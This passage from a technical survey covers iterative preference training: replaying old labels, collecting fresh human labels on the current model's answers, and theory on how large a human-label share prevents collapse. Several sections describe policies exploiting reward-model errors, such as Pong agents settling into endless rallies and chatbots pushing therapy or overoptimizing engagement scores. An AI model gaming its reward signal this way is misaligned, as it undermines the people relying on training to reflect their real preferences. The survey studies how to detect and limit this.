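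where β sets the scale and α is the length penalty. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a new pair. The next round then trains on 9,600 pairs, a share γ of them from the original preference dataset and the rest newly self-labeled. The researchers call this experience replay, after a technique for preventing a network from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones.

Unlike accumulation, DICE's replay discards the self-labeled pairs from earlier rounds and keeps the original data at a constant share γ of the training set. In the regression from the previous section, this would limit the total drift from a repeated labeling bias b to b × (1 − γ)/γ, or 9b if a tenth of the data are original.

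The original pairs come from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, although the paper describes them as human preference data. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a loop keeps labels from an outside model rather than from people.

The researchers varied γ on two base models and reported these length-controlled win rates, in percent:

| Share of original pairs | Zephyr 7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Zephyr 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
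|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.88 | 17.6 | 26.93 | 39.1 |
| 10% | not tested | not tested | 27.55 | 39.1 |
| 25% | 17.87 | 16.1 | 24.78 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 20.71 | 18.4 | 23.59 | 32.2 |
| 75% | 16.90 | 14.9 | 22.57 | 27.4 |
| 100% | 13.40 | 13.0 | 22.50 | 24.5 |

The harm from too much old data is much clearer than the benefit from a little. On Llama 3, replaying a tenth was barely better than replaying none, and larger shares lowered both scores. On Zephyr, replaying half was best, but a quarter was worse than none, which suggests that differences of a point or two are partly noise. The Arena-Hard confidence intervals for no replay and half replay also overlap. The researchers say the best share differs because Llama 3 writes better answers, so its self-labeled pairs need less old data to supplement them.

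The timing of the gains on Zephyr is more favorable to replay. Replay made almost no difference in the first round, after which the model scored 19.03% on AlpacaEval with half replay and 18.88% without it. In the second round, the model with replay rose to 20.71%, while the one without it did not improve. One would expect this pattern if replay protects against inherited labeling errors, since the first round has few to inherit.

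But even with replay, DICE's scores fell in a third round, from 20.71% to 14.02% on Zephyr and from 27.55% to 20.61% on Llama 3. The researchers suspect that using the same prompts every round contributed to the drop.

### Training time and a shrinking human share

Keeping old pairs adds training, and how much this matters depends on which model trains on them. In Wolf and colleagues' setup, the reward model made five passes over its data in batches of 32, or about 156 steps in the first round and 625 in the fourth. Both numbers are small compared with the 6,000 steps for the much larger policy. In a DPO loop without a separate reward model, the old pairs train the policy itself, so they lengthen the part of the process that takes the most compute.

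The other drawback is that the human share of the data shrinks, falling to 1/n after n equal batches if only the first is human-labeled. AI labels are cheap, so later batches will often be larger and the share will fall faster. With 1,000 human pairs at the start and 10,000 AI-labeled pairs in each later round, people supply 9% of the data in the second round and about 1% in the tenth. *RLTHF* (2025) warns that a small set of human labels is likely to be overshadowed in this way. Developers can counter this by repeating the human labels or by fixing their share as DICE does.

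Giving the earlier labels more weight has a limit, because the same pairs return every round. Zephyr scored 12.69% on AlpacaEval before any extra training. Training on the original pairs alone raised its score to 13.40% in one round, then cut it to 4.58% in the next. The researchers attribute the fall to overfitting and outdated data. DICE also takes the latest policy as the new reference each round. This cannot be the main cause, since a run that kept the original reference fell almost as far, to 4.96%, but it could be part of the reason. DPO measures how far apart two answers are relative to the reference, so with a new reference every repeated pair starts again at zero, and training pushes its answers further apart however well the policy already separates them. Llama 3's score, by contrast, stayed at about 22%.

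### Old pairs and new answers

The DICE researchers also give a theoretical reason why old pairs become less useful. DPO can reduce its loss on a pair to zero just by reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero. Suppose the policy now gives 80% probability to a bad answer that appears in no old pair. Training on the old pairs does not directly lower that probability, and until it falls, the best answer cannot have more than 20%. If the policy generates new answers for labeling, the bad answer will almost certainly be among them, and labelers can then reject it. The argument treats every answer as separate, but a neural network applies some of what it learns to similar answers, so in practice old pairs lose only part of their value. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) likewise found that DPO on newly generated pairs consistently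 beat DPO on a fixed set.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models trained on earlier human labels predict new ones. The models were part of Meta's training of its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between September and December 2024, the team trained four reward models, each on all the human preference labels collected up to that point. For static labels, annotators judged answers in existing conversations, and for interactive labels, they chatted with the character themselves. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on each batch just before and just after that batch was added to the training data. Guessing would give 50%.

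| Batch | Static, before | Static, after | Interactive, before | Interactive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

The old labels were nearly useless for predicting the next interactive batch. The policy's changing answers may not be the only reason, because the conversations changed too. The reward model retained what it had already learned when new batches were added. Its accuracy on the September batch rose slightly, from 72.5% to 74.2% for static labels and from 60.8% to 64.4% for interactive ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this to their consistent annotation guidelines. If the guidelines had changed, old and new labels could have contradicted each other, making it less attractive to keep them all.

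Meta's policy overoptimized at least once, even though the reward model was trained on all past human labels. The reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. In a live test, one of the two measures of user engagement fell by 2.9% and the other barely changed. The team then began treating a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

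Discarding old data can also make a model lose skills. *Llama 2* (2023) describes training the third version of Meta's chat model only on answers sampled from the second. The model improved overall but got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. The paper reports that bringing back the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this, but it gives no figures. These were answers for the policy to imitate, not preference labels, but replay should prevent this kind of forgetting.

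For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available in each of six rounds, after filtering out pairs with similar answers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). DPO used mainly the latest batches, so that the pairs would resemble the policy's current output. The paper contains no comparison with other arrangements, but this one fits the rest of the evidence. Wolf and colleagues' reward models improved with every extra label, whereas DICE's policies did worse when most of their pairs were old.

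In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), leaving the older preference data out of reward-model retraining made the reward model slightly worse and harmed the policy even less. The researchers suspect that the older data prevent forgetting but capture the improved answers of later rounds less well.

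## Collecting new human labels on the current model's answers

Old preference labels become less useful during training because the policy stops writing the answers they describe. Training moves the policy toward answers that the reward model scores highly, including some that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Suppose a prompt has 100 equally good answers, and the reward model misjudges each by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. It overrates its top-scoring answer by about 2.5 points on average, and the policy learns to write that answer. A new human label on that answer corrects the error the policy is exploiting, whereas a label on one of the other 99 mostly corrects an error that would have done no harm.

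In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their preference pairs in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. The gap is the part of the policy's apparent progress that came from exploiting the first model. It probably understates this exploitation, since two models trained on similar labels share some of their mistakes.

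### Labeling what the learner does: DAgger

The remedy of labeling the learner's current behavior predates language models. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, developed it for programs that learn a task by copying an expert. In plain imitation, the expert performs the task and the learner learns to match the expert's action in each situation. But the learner's first mistake can take it into situations the expert never entered, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to make more mistakes.

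Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the expert supplies the right action for every situation the learner reached.
3. These labels join all the earlier ones, and a new learner trains on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the version that does best on a validation test is the final one.

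If the task has T steps and each step costs at most 1, the two methods have these guarantees:

Plain imitation: cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

DAgger: cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε′ + a constant

In plain imitation, ε is the learner's error rate in the situations the expert visits. Over T steps, the learner makes about Tε mistakes, and each can spoil up to T later steps, which gives T²ε. For DAgger, ε′ is the lowest error rate any single policy of the chosen type could have achieved over all the situations the learners reached. The factor u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. With 500 steps, error rates of 0.001 and u equal to 5, the term that grows with T is 250 for plain imitation and 2.5 for DAgger.

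The better bound requires mistakes to be recoverable. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The loss must also be bounded and strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single minimum), or the training method must be "no-regret", meaning its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and with limited data per round the proven requirement grows with the square of uT. The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last.

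In practice, DAgger needed far fewer rounds than the theory requires. In a racing game, a controller trained on a human driver's laps kept falling off the track, even when trained on more laps, because good laps contain few examples of recovery. With DAgger, the controller almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from farther away, so its demonstrations never included that situation.

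### Where the analogy breaks

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model (2024)* describes the same kind of loop for preferences. Each round uses all past labels to choose two policies, both policies answer the same prompts, and a labeler picks the better answer to each prompt. As in DAgger, each round adds labels on the current learner's outputs to the labels from earlier rounds.

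DAgger's guarantee does not carry over to RLHF. DAgger's expert supplies the right action, while a preference label only identifies the better of two answers, which may both be bad. DAgger's learner also copies its labels directly, so a low error in the situations it reaches means that it performs well. In RLHF, the labels train a reward model, which can be accurate on the current policy's answers and still be wrong about the next policy's. New labels are therefore always one round behind, and the reward model becomes less reliable the further the policy moves in a round.

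DAgger's analysis also treats the expert's actions as the standard to match, but Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Neural networks also lack the bowl-shaped losses that the analysis assumes. The analogy is therefore a good reason to expect new labels to help, but only experiments with preferences can show that they do.

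### Labels collected only in advance

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested an early version of this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari players using human comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. Labeling continued while the policy and reward model trained, and the reward model used all the comparisons collected so far.

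In one variation, the researchers collected every label at the beginning of training instead of throughout, and performance was poor. In Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The labels in this test came from the game's true score, so human error cannot explain the failure. The early clips showed only part of what the score rewards, and the policy maximized that part.

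They halved the labeling rate each time the elapsed training time doubled, so each doubling received about the same number of labels. The early labels gave the reward model a good start, and the later ones let it adapt to new behavior. In the experiments with human labels, one simulated robot's progress was irregular because a contractor strayed from the usual labeling schedule.

### Repeated batches for language models

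In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts. They sent large batches of comparisons to their labelers and trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) likewise added its second round of labels to the first when training an agent to build towers on request.

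The labels available to Stiennon and colleagues' reward model grew over four versions, from about 10,800 to 41,900, then 47,100 and finally 64,700. They tested the third version for overoptimization by training policies against it with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training the labelers liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. Only about 6% of that version's labels involved a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Of the 17,600 labels added for the final version, more than two-thirds included a summary from a policy trained against the third. The researchers did not isolate how much these labels helped.

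The newest answers are also the hardest to compare. The researchers agreed with one another on about 80% of comparisons between a supervised model's summary and a human-written one, but on only about 65% when both summaries came from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning. The labels most useful for training a reward model are therefore likely to be the noisiest.

Another risk of collecting labels over many months is that labelers' standards change, which Stiennon and colleagues call labeler drift. To check for it, they included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Because the kinds of summary being compared stayed the same, a shift in how often labelers chose one kind would probably mean their standards had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant. The check takes little effort and is worth copying, but it could miss a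 change in how labelers judge something that only newer policies write.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues made updating routine. Their comparisons of how helpful two answers were came from three sources:

| Source of the answers | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 |
| The best of several samples, usually 16, according to a reward model | 52,000 |
| Policies trained with RLHF, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 |

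For each update, the team mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. The policies did not continue from the previous week's weights, which also avoids the failure Wolf and colleagues saw in policies carried over from round to round. Because RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, the team often gave crowdworkers several versions at once, including snapshots from different stages of training.

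Bai and colleagues then compared newer labels with an equal number of old ones, a comparison missing from Wolf and colleagues' experiment. They trained one policy using only labels on the starting model's answers, and another using the same number of labels drawn evenly from all three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy. This is strong evidence that labels on newer answers are more useful than additional labels on old ones, although part of the advantage may come from the labelers, because the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and Bai and colleagues expect that its quality improved.

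Researchers also have to ask labelers the right question. For harmful requests, crowdworkers chose the more harmful of two answers, so the reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of skillful replies to learn from. At one stage, many policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this, and the researchers planned to ask people for the best answer instead.

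### Llama 2

For *Llama 2*, Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew as more annotators joined and became faster. *Decoding Alignment (2025)*, a survey of how developers choose and use such data, notes that Meta trained its first reward models on public preference datasets while still collecting its own.

As the policy improved, annotators rated far more pairs as nearly equal and fewer as clearly different. Meta's annotators recorded how much better the chosen answer was, and Meta trained the reward model to separate the two answers' scores by more when the preference was stronger. This should limit the harm from near-ties, because doubtful preferences then affect the scores less than clear ones. Meta did not train a comparable model without the new labels, so we can't tell from these batches how much the labels contributed.

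### Meta's character models

Nie and colleagues describe a more recent form of this process at Meta, which produced 15 versions of a character chatbot in about a year. After each release, the team collected conversations from internal testers and from users. It removed private or unsafe material and near-duplicates, then adjusted the mix so that at least 10% of the sample were first turns and no character accounted for more than 3%.

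Annotators then ranked pairs of answers. Some answers came from a pool of policies, and others came from prompting a model to rewrite an answer. The team filtered out pairs based on differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model would not learn to rely on either.

As the previous section described, reward models trained on earlier batches did little better than chance on the next interactive one. The December batch also shows how much the age of the labels matters:

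| Newest batch in the reward model's training | Accuracy on December's static labels | Accuracy on December's interactive labels |
|---|---|---|
| September | 57.5% | 51.3% |
| October | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| November | 61.9% | 54.6% |
| December | 74.2% | 66.9% |

Adding the October labels hardly helped, and the November labels helped less than the December labels did. The final reward model's accuracy on October's interactive labels was 1.3 points lower than just after they arrived, but its accuracy had not dropped on any other set of labels.

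Prompts also become outdated as the model changes. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. In a live test, the newer prompts raised one of two measures of user engagement by 10.6% and the other by 1.6%. Since a conversation includes the model's own earlier replies, old conversations train the policy to continue from replies it might no longer give.

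The team also tested whether each pair needs more than one annotator. They had three annotators judge the same pairs, then trained reward models on unanimous labels, on all labels, or on one label picked at random. Tested against single labels, the models scored 58.9% to 60.2%, close to the 59.0% of an untrained baseline. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, they scored about 71%, compared with 66.8% for the baseline. Training on random single labels worked as well as training on unanimous ones. Extra annotators are therefore more useful for the evaluation set than for the training set, at least for a subjective goal like engagement.

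Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, but the team did not test the process without new labels. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of answer quality. The accuracy results are better evidence about stale labels because they compare reward models on the same pairs.

### What other developers do

Few developers publish this much detail. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an RLHF textbook, that as of 2026 no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is also unknown. Developers still generally want labels on answers from the model they are training, or at least from a closely related model.

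Lambert describes a typical small contract with a labeling company as six weeks of weekly deliveries. Developers use the early batches to correct the instructions and often discard much of that data because its quality is low. They hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If their training pipeline is not ready when a batch arrives, the data may be stale before they can use it.

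In a 2024 post in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert gave more mundane reasons for working in rounds: labeling companies deliver data in batches, and small training runs expose problems before all the data has arrived. Lambert counted five rounds of preference training for Llama 2 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron. Because teams may work in rounds for these practical reasons, the number of rounds is weak evidence of how quickly labels go stale. In the same post, Lambert recalled that a Hugging Face team working under a small contract had tried and failed to reuse preference data collected for one model on another.

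### How to run a round

The following procedure combines practices from these projects with the earlier results on accumulating labels and restarting the policy. It assumes that people supply all the labels and that a separate reward model scores the policy's answers during training. Nobody has tested the whole procedure against a simpler one.

1. Choose the policies that will write the answers. Most should come from the latest policy, with some from other recent versions for variety.
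2. Draw prompts from current conversations, remove near-duplicates, and limit how much any one topic or user group contributes.
3. Generate two answers to each prompt. Check whether the pairs differ mainly in length or formatting, and filter out those that do.
4. Add a fixed set of comparisons that appears in every batch to detect labeler drift. Give some of the other pairs to several people, and reserve these for evaluation.
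5. Ask people which answer is better and by how much. Keep the guidelines the same from round to round, and record any change that is unavoidable.
6. Before training, test the old reward model on the new labels. Accuracy well below its usual level means that the answers, the prompts or the labelers' standards have changed. The fixed comparisons help to tell whether it was the labelers.
7. Combine the new training labels with all the earlier human labels, and retrain the reward model from its original checkpoint. Test it on the reserved pairs from every batch, so that forgetting becomes visible.
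8. Train the policy from its supervised checkpoint. Stop if the reward model's preference for the new policy becomes suspiciously strong, for which Nie and colleagues use a limit of 65%.
9. Have people compare the new policy with the previous one on prompts that neither saw in training. If the new policy wins, use it to write the answers for the next round. If it loses although the reward model preferred it, label more of its answers and retrain the reward model before training another policy.

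## What share of the data must be human, in theory

The procedure above assumes that people supply every label. If an AI labeler supplies some of them, developers must decide how much of each round people will still label. Simple statistical models have exact answers, but these range from "any share above zero" to "nearly everything" because researchers define failure differently and make different assumptions about which data the loop keeps. The answer also depends heavily on whether the AI labeler's errors are random or systematic.

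### A new human batch every round

In the simplest case, the model has to learn a single number, such as how much an extra hundred words adds to an answer's quality. Each round has three steps:

1. People supply a new batch of labels. Their average misses the true number by a random error with variance v.
2. The previous model generates an equally large batch. These labels scatter around that model's own estimate, so their average inherits its error and adds a new random error, also with variance v.
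3. The new estimate is a weighted average of the two, with weight w on the human batch and 1 − w on the synthetic one. The loop then discards both batches.

The variances of independent errors add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight. If V_t is the error variance after t such rounds, then

V_t = w²v + (1 − w)²(V_{t−1} + v)

The first model trains on human labels alone, so V_0 = v. The error settles at the value V that a further round leaves unchanged. Setting V_t and V_{t−1} both equal to V gives

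V = v × [w² + (1 − w)²] / [1 − (1 − w)²]

| Weight on the human batch | After 4 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human labels only) | 1.00v | 1.00v | 1.00v |
| 0.618 | 0.62v | 0.62v | 0.62v |
| 0.5 | 0.67v | 0.67v | 0.67v |
| 1/3 | 1.00v | 1.00v | 1.00v |
| 0.1 | 2.9v | 3.9v | 4.3v |
| 0.01 | 4.7v | 9.8v | 49v |
| 0 (synthetic labels only) | 5.0v | 11v | no limit |

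The error is lowest where w² + w = 1, which gives w = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Synthetic labels can help because the previous model retains some information from human batches that the loop has since discarded. They help only if w is above 1/3, because below that the noise they add outweighs the information they preserve.

Any positive weight on human labels keeps the error from growing forever, but a small weight gives a very loose bound. At w = 0.01, the error takes more than a hundred rounds to get close to its limit of 49v. After four rounds it is 4.7v, almost the same as with no new human labels. Preference training runs are usually short, so a 1% human weight does almost nothing to reduce random error in them.

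### Larger models and unequal batches

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) proves the same long-run formula for a broad family of models that includes linear and logistic regression, provided the batches are large. In the paper's simulations of several of these models, with 100 human and 100 synthetic examples per round, the best weight was always about 0.62.

The rule that any positive human weight is enough has one known exception. When the task is to estimate both the mean and the spread of a normal distribution, the error grows without limit if the human weight is below roughly one divided by the number of synthetic samples, or about 1% for 100 synthetic samples.

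In practice the synthetic batch is usually the larger one. If k is the number of human labels per synthetic label, the best weight is

w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

and the long-run error is w* times v. With ten synthetic labels for every human one, k is 0.1, the best weight is 0.27 and the error is 0.27v. Simply pooling all the labels gives people a weight of only 0.09 and an error of 0.52v. That is about twice the minimum but still lower than the error from the new human batch alone.

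This result differs from the table, where a weight of 0.1 led to an error of 4.3v, because the synthetic batch is a different size. A batch ten times as large averages out nine-tenths of its own sampling noise, so the next model picks up little error beyond the previous model's. A 10% human share can therefore be harmful or adequate, because the random error also depends on how the other 90% was generated.

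*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2026) extends the analysis to linear regression with more parameters than examples, which is closer to a neural network. Many sets of parameters then fit the labels exactly. If training picks the smallest of them, the golden-ratio weight is again the best. It minimizes the part of the error that comes from noise. Mixing in synthetic labels does not change the rest of the error, which arises because the examples don't constrain some directions in the parameter space.

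They also let the weight vary from round to round. The best sequence begins 0.667, 0.625, 0.619 and soon becomes indistinguishable from the fixed weight, so varying the weight gains almost nothing.

The answer changes under ridge regression, which penalizes large parameters. In the cases that Garg and colleagues could solve, the best weight for human data is between one half and 1, and it approaches 1 as the penalty grows. This is because the penalty causes the repeated shrinkage described earlier, a systematic error that giving human data more weight counteracts.

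In most of this work, every example receives both a human and a synthetic label. Garg and colleagues also considered a loop in which only some of the examples get human labels, as in most preference datasets. They showed that pooling the two kinds of labels cannot prevent collapse for some ratios of parameters to examples. For models with more parameters than data, it is therefore not safe to assume that any positive share of human labels is enough.

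### Systematic error requires a much larger share

The next figures extend the recursion above to systematic errors and do not come from the papers. As before, each synthetic batch adds the same error b to whatever the previous model already had wrong, while human labels have no such error. The accumulated error after t rounds is then

B_t = (1 − w)(B_{t−1} + b)

and it settles at b(1 − w)/w. At w = 0.5 this is b, and at w = 0.1 it is 9b. At w = 0.01 it is 99b. The same formula gave the limit on drift for DICE's replay of original pairs, because it does not depend on whether the human labels are new.

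A frozen labeler with the same bias shifts the result by only b(1 − w), which is 0.9b at a human weight of 0.1.

The table compares random and systematic error in the long run, with the human weight either set to minimize random error or left to simple pooling:

| Synthetic labels per human label | Method | Human weight | Random error (variance) | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best for random error | 0.618 | 0.62v | 0.62b |
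| 1 | Pooling | 0.5 | 0.67v | 1b |
| 10 | Best for random error | 0.27 | 0.27v | 2.7b |
| 10 | Pooling | 0.091 | 0.52v | 10b |
| 100 | Best for random error | 0.095 | 0.10v | 9.5b |
| 100 | Pooling | 0.0099 | 0.50v | 100b |

With pooling, the systematic error is b times the number of synthetic labels per human label. At a hundred synthetic labels per human label, the systematic error is therefore 100b, even though that ratio looks excellent if only random error is considered.

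A small bias is enough to cancel the benefit of synthetic labels. If the two batches are equally large and b equals the typical random error of one human batch (the square root of v), the total squared error at the golden-ratio weight is exactly v, the same as with the new human labels alone. The best weight rises to about 0.79, which only lowers the total to 0.77v. Larger human batches reduce v but not b, so they leave less to gain from a biased AI labeler.

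He, Xu and Cheng define model collapse as an error that stays above some fixed level no matter how large the batches are. A constant b would count as collapse under this definition, even though the error stops growing. Their guarantee against collapse assumes that b is zero.

### Keeping the old human labels

The golden-ratio weight is the best choice only if developers discard the human labels from earlier rounds. If people label a batch of the same size every round and developers keep all of them, a model trained on t human batches has an error of v/t. Two batches give an error of 0.5v, below the 0.62v that the optimal mixture of one human batch and an equal synthetic batch can reach. After ten batches the error is 0.1v.

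He, Xu and Cheng say their setup is most relevant when old data are no longer available, for instance because a privacy law limits how long a company may store them. They also show that the previous model can partly replace the lost data. With plenty of synthetic data and a weight chosen to suit the planned number of rounds T, the error can fall as log T/T, nearly as fast as with all the human data.

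Preference training is somewhere in between. Old labels lose value as the policy changes, so v/t is too optimistic, but the earlier evidence on reward models suggests old labels are still worth keeping.

Turgeman and Tirer studied loops that keep all their data but in which human and synthetic data cannot be distinguished. As an earlier section described, a constant human share brings the error of the estimated mean to zero, but the speed depends on the share. If less than half of every new batch is synthetic, the error falls at the best possible rate. If more than half is synthetic, the error falls more slowly, and the rate approaches zero as the human share does.

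For batches of constant size, a short calculation shows that if the human share h is below one half, the squared error after t rounds falls roughly as t^(−2h). This agrees with the more general bound by Wang, Niu and Li. Halving the squared error takes about twice as many rounds when the human share is at least one half, but about 32 times as many when it is 10%.

Keeping the data from every round does not lower the ceiling on systematic error either. With a human share of 10% and a bias of b in each round's synthetic labels, the same calculation gives an error of 1.6b by round ten if the loop pools all its data, and 5.5b if it discards data from earlier rounds. In both cases the error then keeps rising toward 9b. A developer can lower the ceiling by recording which labels came from people and giving those labels more weight in later training. Recording this is hard for anyone collecting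 text from the web, but simple for a developer who ordered the labels.

### Other definitions of success

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, asked a more modest question, whether a small deviation from a good model dies out. They considered a fixed set of real data that the loop reuses every round. Their theorem guarantees stability if

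λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

where λ is the amount of synthetic data relative to real data, ε measures how far the first model is from the real distribution, and L and α describe the shape of the likelihood. If the first model is perfect, ε is zero and λ must be below one half, so at least two-thirds of the data must be real. A worse first model needs a larger share.

This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In the averaging example, each round multiplies an inherited error by 1 − w, so the error shrinks toward zero at any positive weight. Bertrand and colleagues' condition is stricter because it covers far more kinds of models. Their result applies only near a good model, so it does not cover a loop that has already drifted far.

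A training loop can be stable without improving the model. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues compared loops that used only synthetic data, loops that added a fixed real dataset, and loops that added new real data every round. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) summarizes these experiments as showing that only the loops with new real data every round avoided degradation. In those loops, a modest amount of synthetic data could even improve the result, but beyond a threshold it did harm. He, Xu and Cheng set out to explain this pattern.

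*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) describes a milder outcome for the fixed-data case. In a closed loop, quality can level off instead of steadily worsening, but at a level below the first model's.

In the regression by Garg and colleagues, reusing the same human batch every round gives a long-run error from noise of v/[w(2 − w)], where w is the weight on the human labels. This error is smallest when w = 1, so adding synthetic labels only increases it. At a weight of 0.5, the error is 1.33v with the old batch and 0.67v with new batches. At a weight of 0.1, it is 5.3v with the old batch and 4.3v with new ones. New labels therefore reduce the error by a much smaller proportion when their weight is small, at least as long as they describe the same kind of answers as the old ones.

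Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the strictest condition in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* They studied a simple language model that estimates the probability of each next token from counts. Each generation trains on the original N real examples plus n synthetic ones from the previous generation. They conclude that n should be exponentially smaller than N to keep each generation's probabilities close to those of the first model.

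For example, suppose the vocabulary has 600 tokens and the probabilities may differ by at most 0.1 in total. With a million real examples of what follows a given context, the theorem guarantees this limit for at most five synthetic examples, and with ten million, for at most eight.

But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the drift, and that bound is far too pessimistic. Each generation is a weighted average of the first model and a batch of synthetic samples, and the synthetic part has weight n/(N + n). Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 in total, so the drift can never exceed 2n/(N + n). In the same case, this limit allows about 52,600 synthetic examples, or 5% of the data. Seddik and colleagues' small transformer, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time, also remained stable when they mixed in real data. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for training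 almost entirely on human data.

### Image models and rare cases

Two papers from November 2026 test human-data shares in generative models closer to those used in practice. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. If a fraction α of each round's data is new and real, an error made m rounds ago is multiplied by (1 − α)^(2m). The recursion above has the same factor, with w in place of α. After ten rounds, about 12% of the error remains if 10% of each round's data is new and real, and less than one millionth remains if 50% is.

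Old errors fade, but every round of training adds new ones. Khelifa and colleagues proved that if these never fall below some minimum, the model cannot converge to the true distribution. Their formula for the total error holds only if the new errors are small and add up to a finite sum. In a 20-round simulation, samples dispersed steadily when 10% of the data was real, spread visibly at 50%, and remained stable at 90%. In the averaging example, 50% would be nearly ideal. The results probably differ because a neural network repeats some of its errors every round, so those errors behave more like b than like random noise.

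An average error can also hide the loss of rare cases. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators on 128 pictures per round, a mixture of T-shirts and a smaller number of bags. A run failed if typical bags appeared less than half as often as they should after six rounds. With bags making up 20% of the real data, the failure rates were:

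| Real images per round | Synthetic images | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | Unaltered | 42% |
| 56% | Unaltered | 9% |
| 56% | Distorted with random noise | 35% |
| 88% | Distorted with random noise | 8% |

The share of real images that was enough when the synthetic images were clean failed in a third of the runs when the researchers slightly distorted them. Rarer categories were harder to preserve. When images of bags made up 1.25% to 12.5% of the data and at most 59% of all images were real, the risk of failure exceeded 20% in 15 of 16 settings, even without distortion.

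In the third setting, typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper frequency after six rounds. A simple count would not have shown this, because a classifier labeled distorted T-shirts as bags, which kept the bag share above a fifth of the generated images.

Batches of 128 are small, so these failure rates do not apply to a preference dataset of 100,000 pairs. But such a dataset may well contain only 128 pairs on a rare medical question. A human share of one half across the whole dataset does not guarantee the same share on that question if people labeled mostly other topics.

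### Comparisons and a policy that seeks out errors

Most of these theories concern models that imitate samples, whereas preference labels are comparisons. He, Xu and Cheng's theorem does cover logistic regression, the usual way to fit preference labels, but it assumes that the model draws its labels at random according to its own probabilities. If the model gives answer A a 60% probability of being better, it should choose A in 60% of such comparisons. An AI labeler normally chooses the answer it scores higher, so it would choose A every time.

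When the labeler is wrong, the human share needed depends heavily on how the labeler chooses its labels. Suppose people prefer answer B in 60% of comparisons, the current labeler favors A, and each new model learns the exact proportions in its training labels. If the labeler sampled its labels from its own predicted probabilities, any positive human share would eventually bring the model to 60% for B. If it always picks its favorite, B's proportion of the labels is 0.6 times the human share. The next labeler switches to B only if that proportion exceeds one half, so people must supply more than 83% of the labels on such pairs. Below that, the mistake persists in every later round. Even if people unanimously preferred B, they would have to supply more than half of the labels.

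This is a worst case, in which the model learns nothing about A and B from other pairs. In a real network, human labels on similar pairs could correct the mistake even if they made up a much smaller share of the data. Still, the example shows that a rule derived for random labels can fail completely for a labeler that always chooses its favorite.

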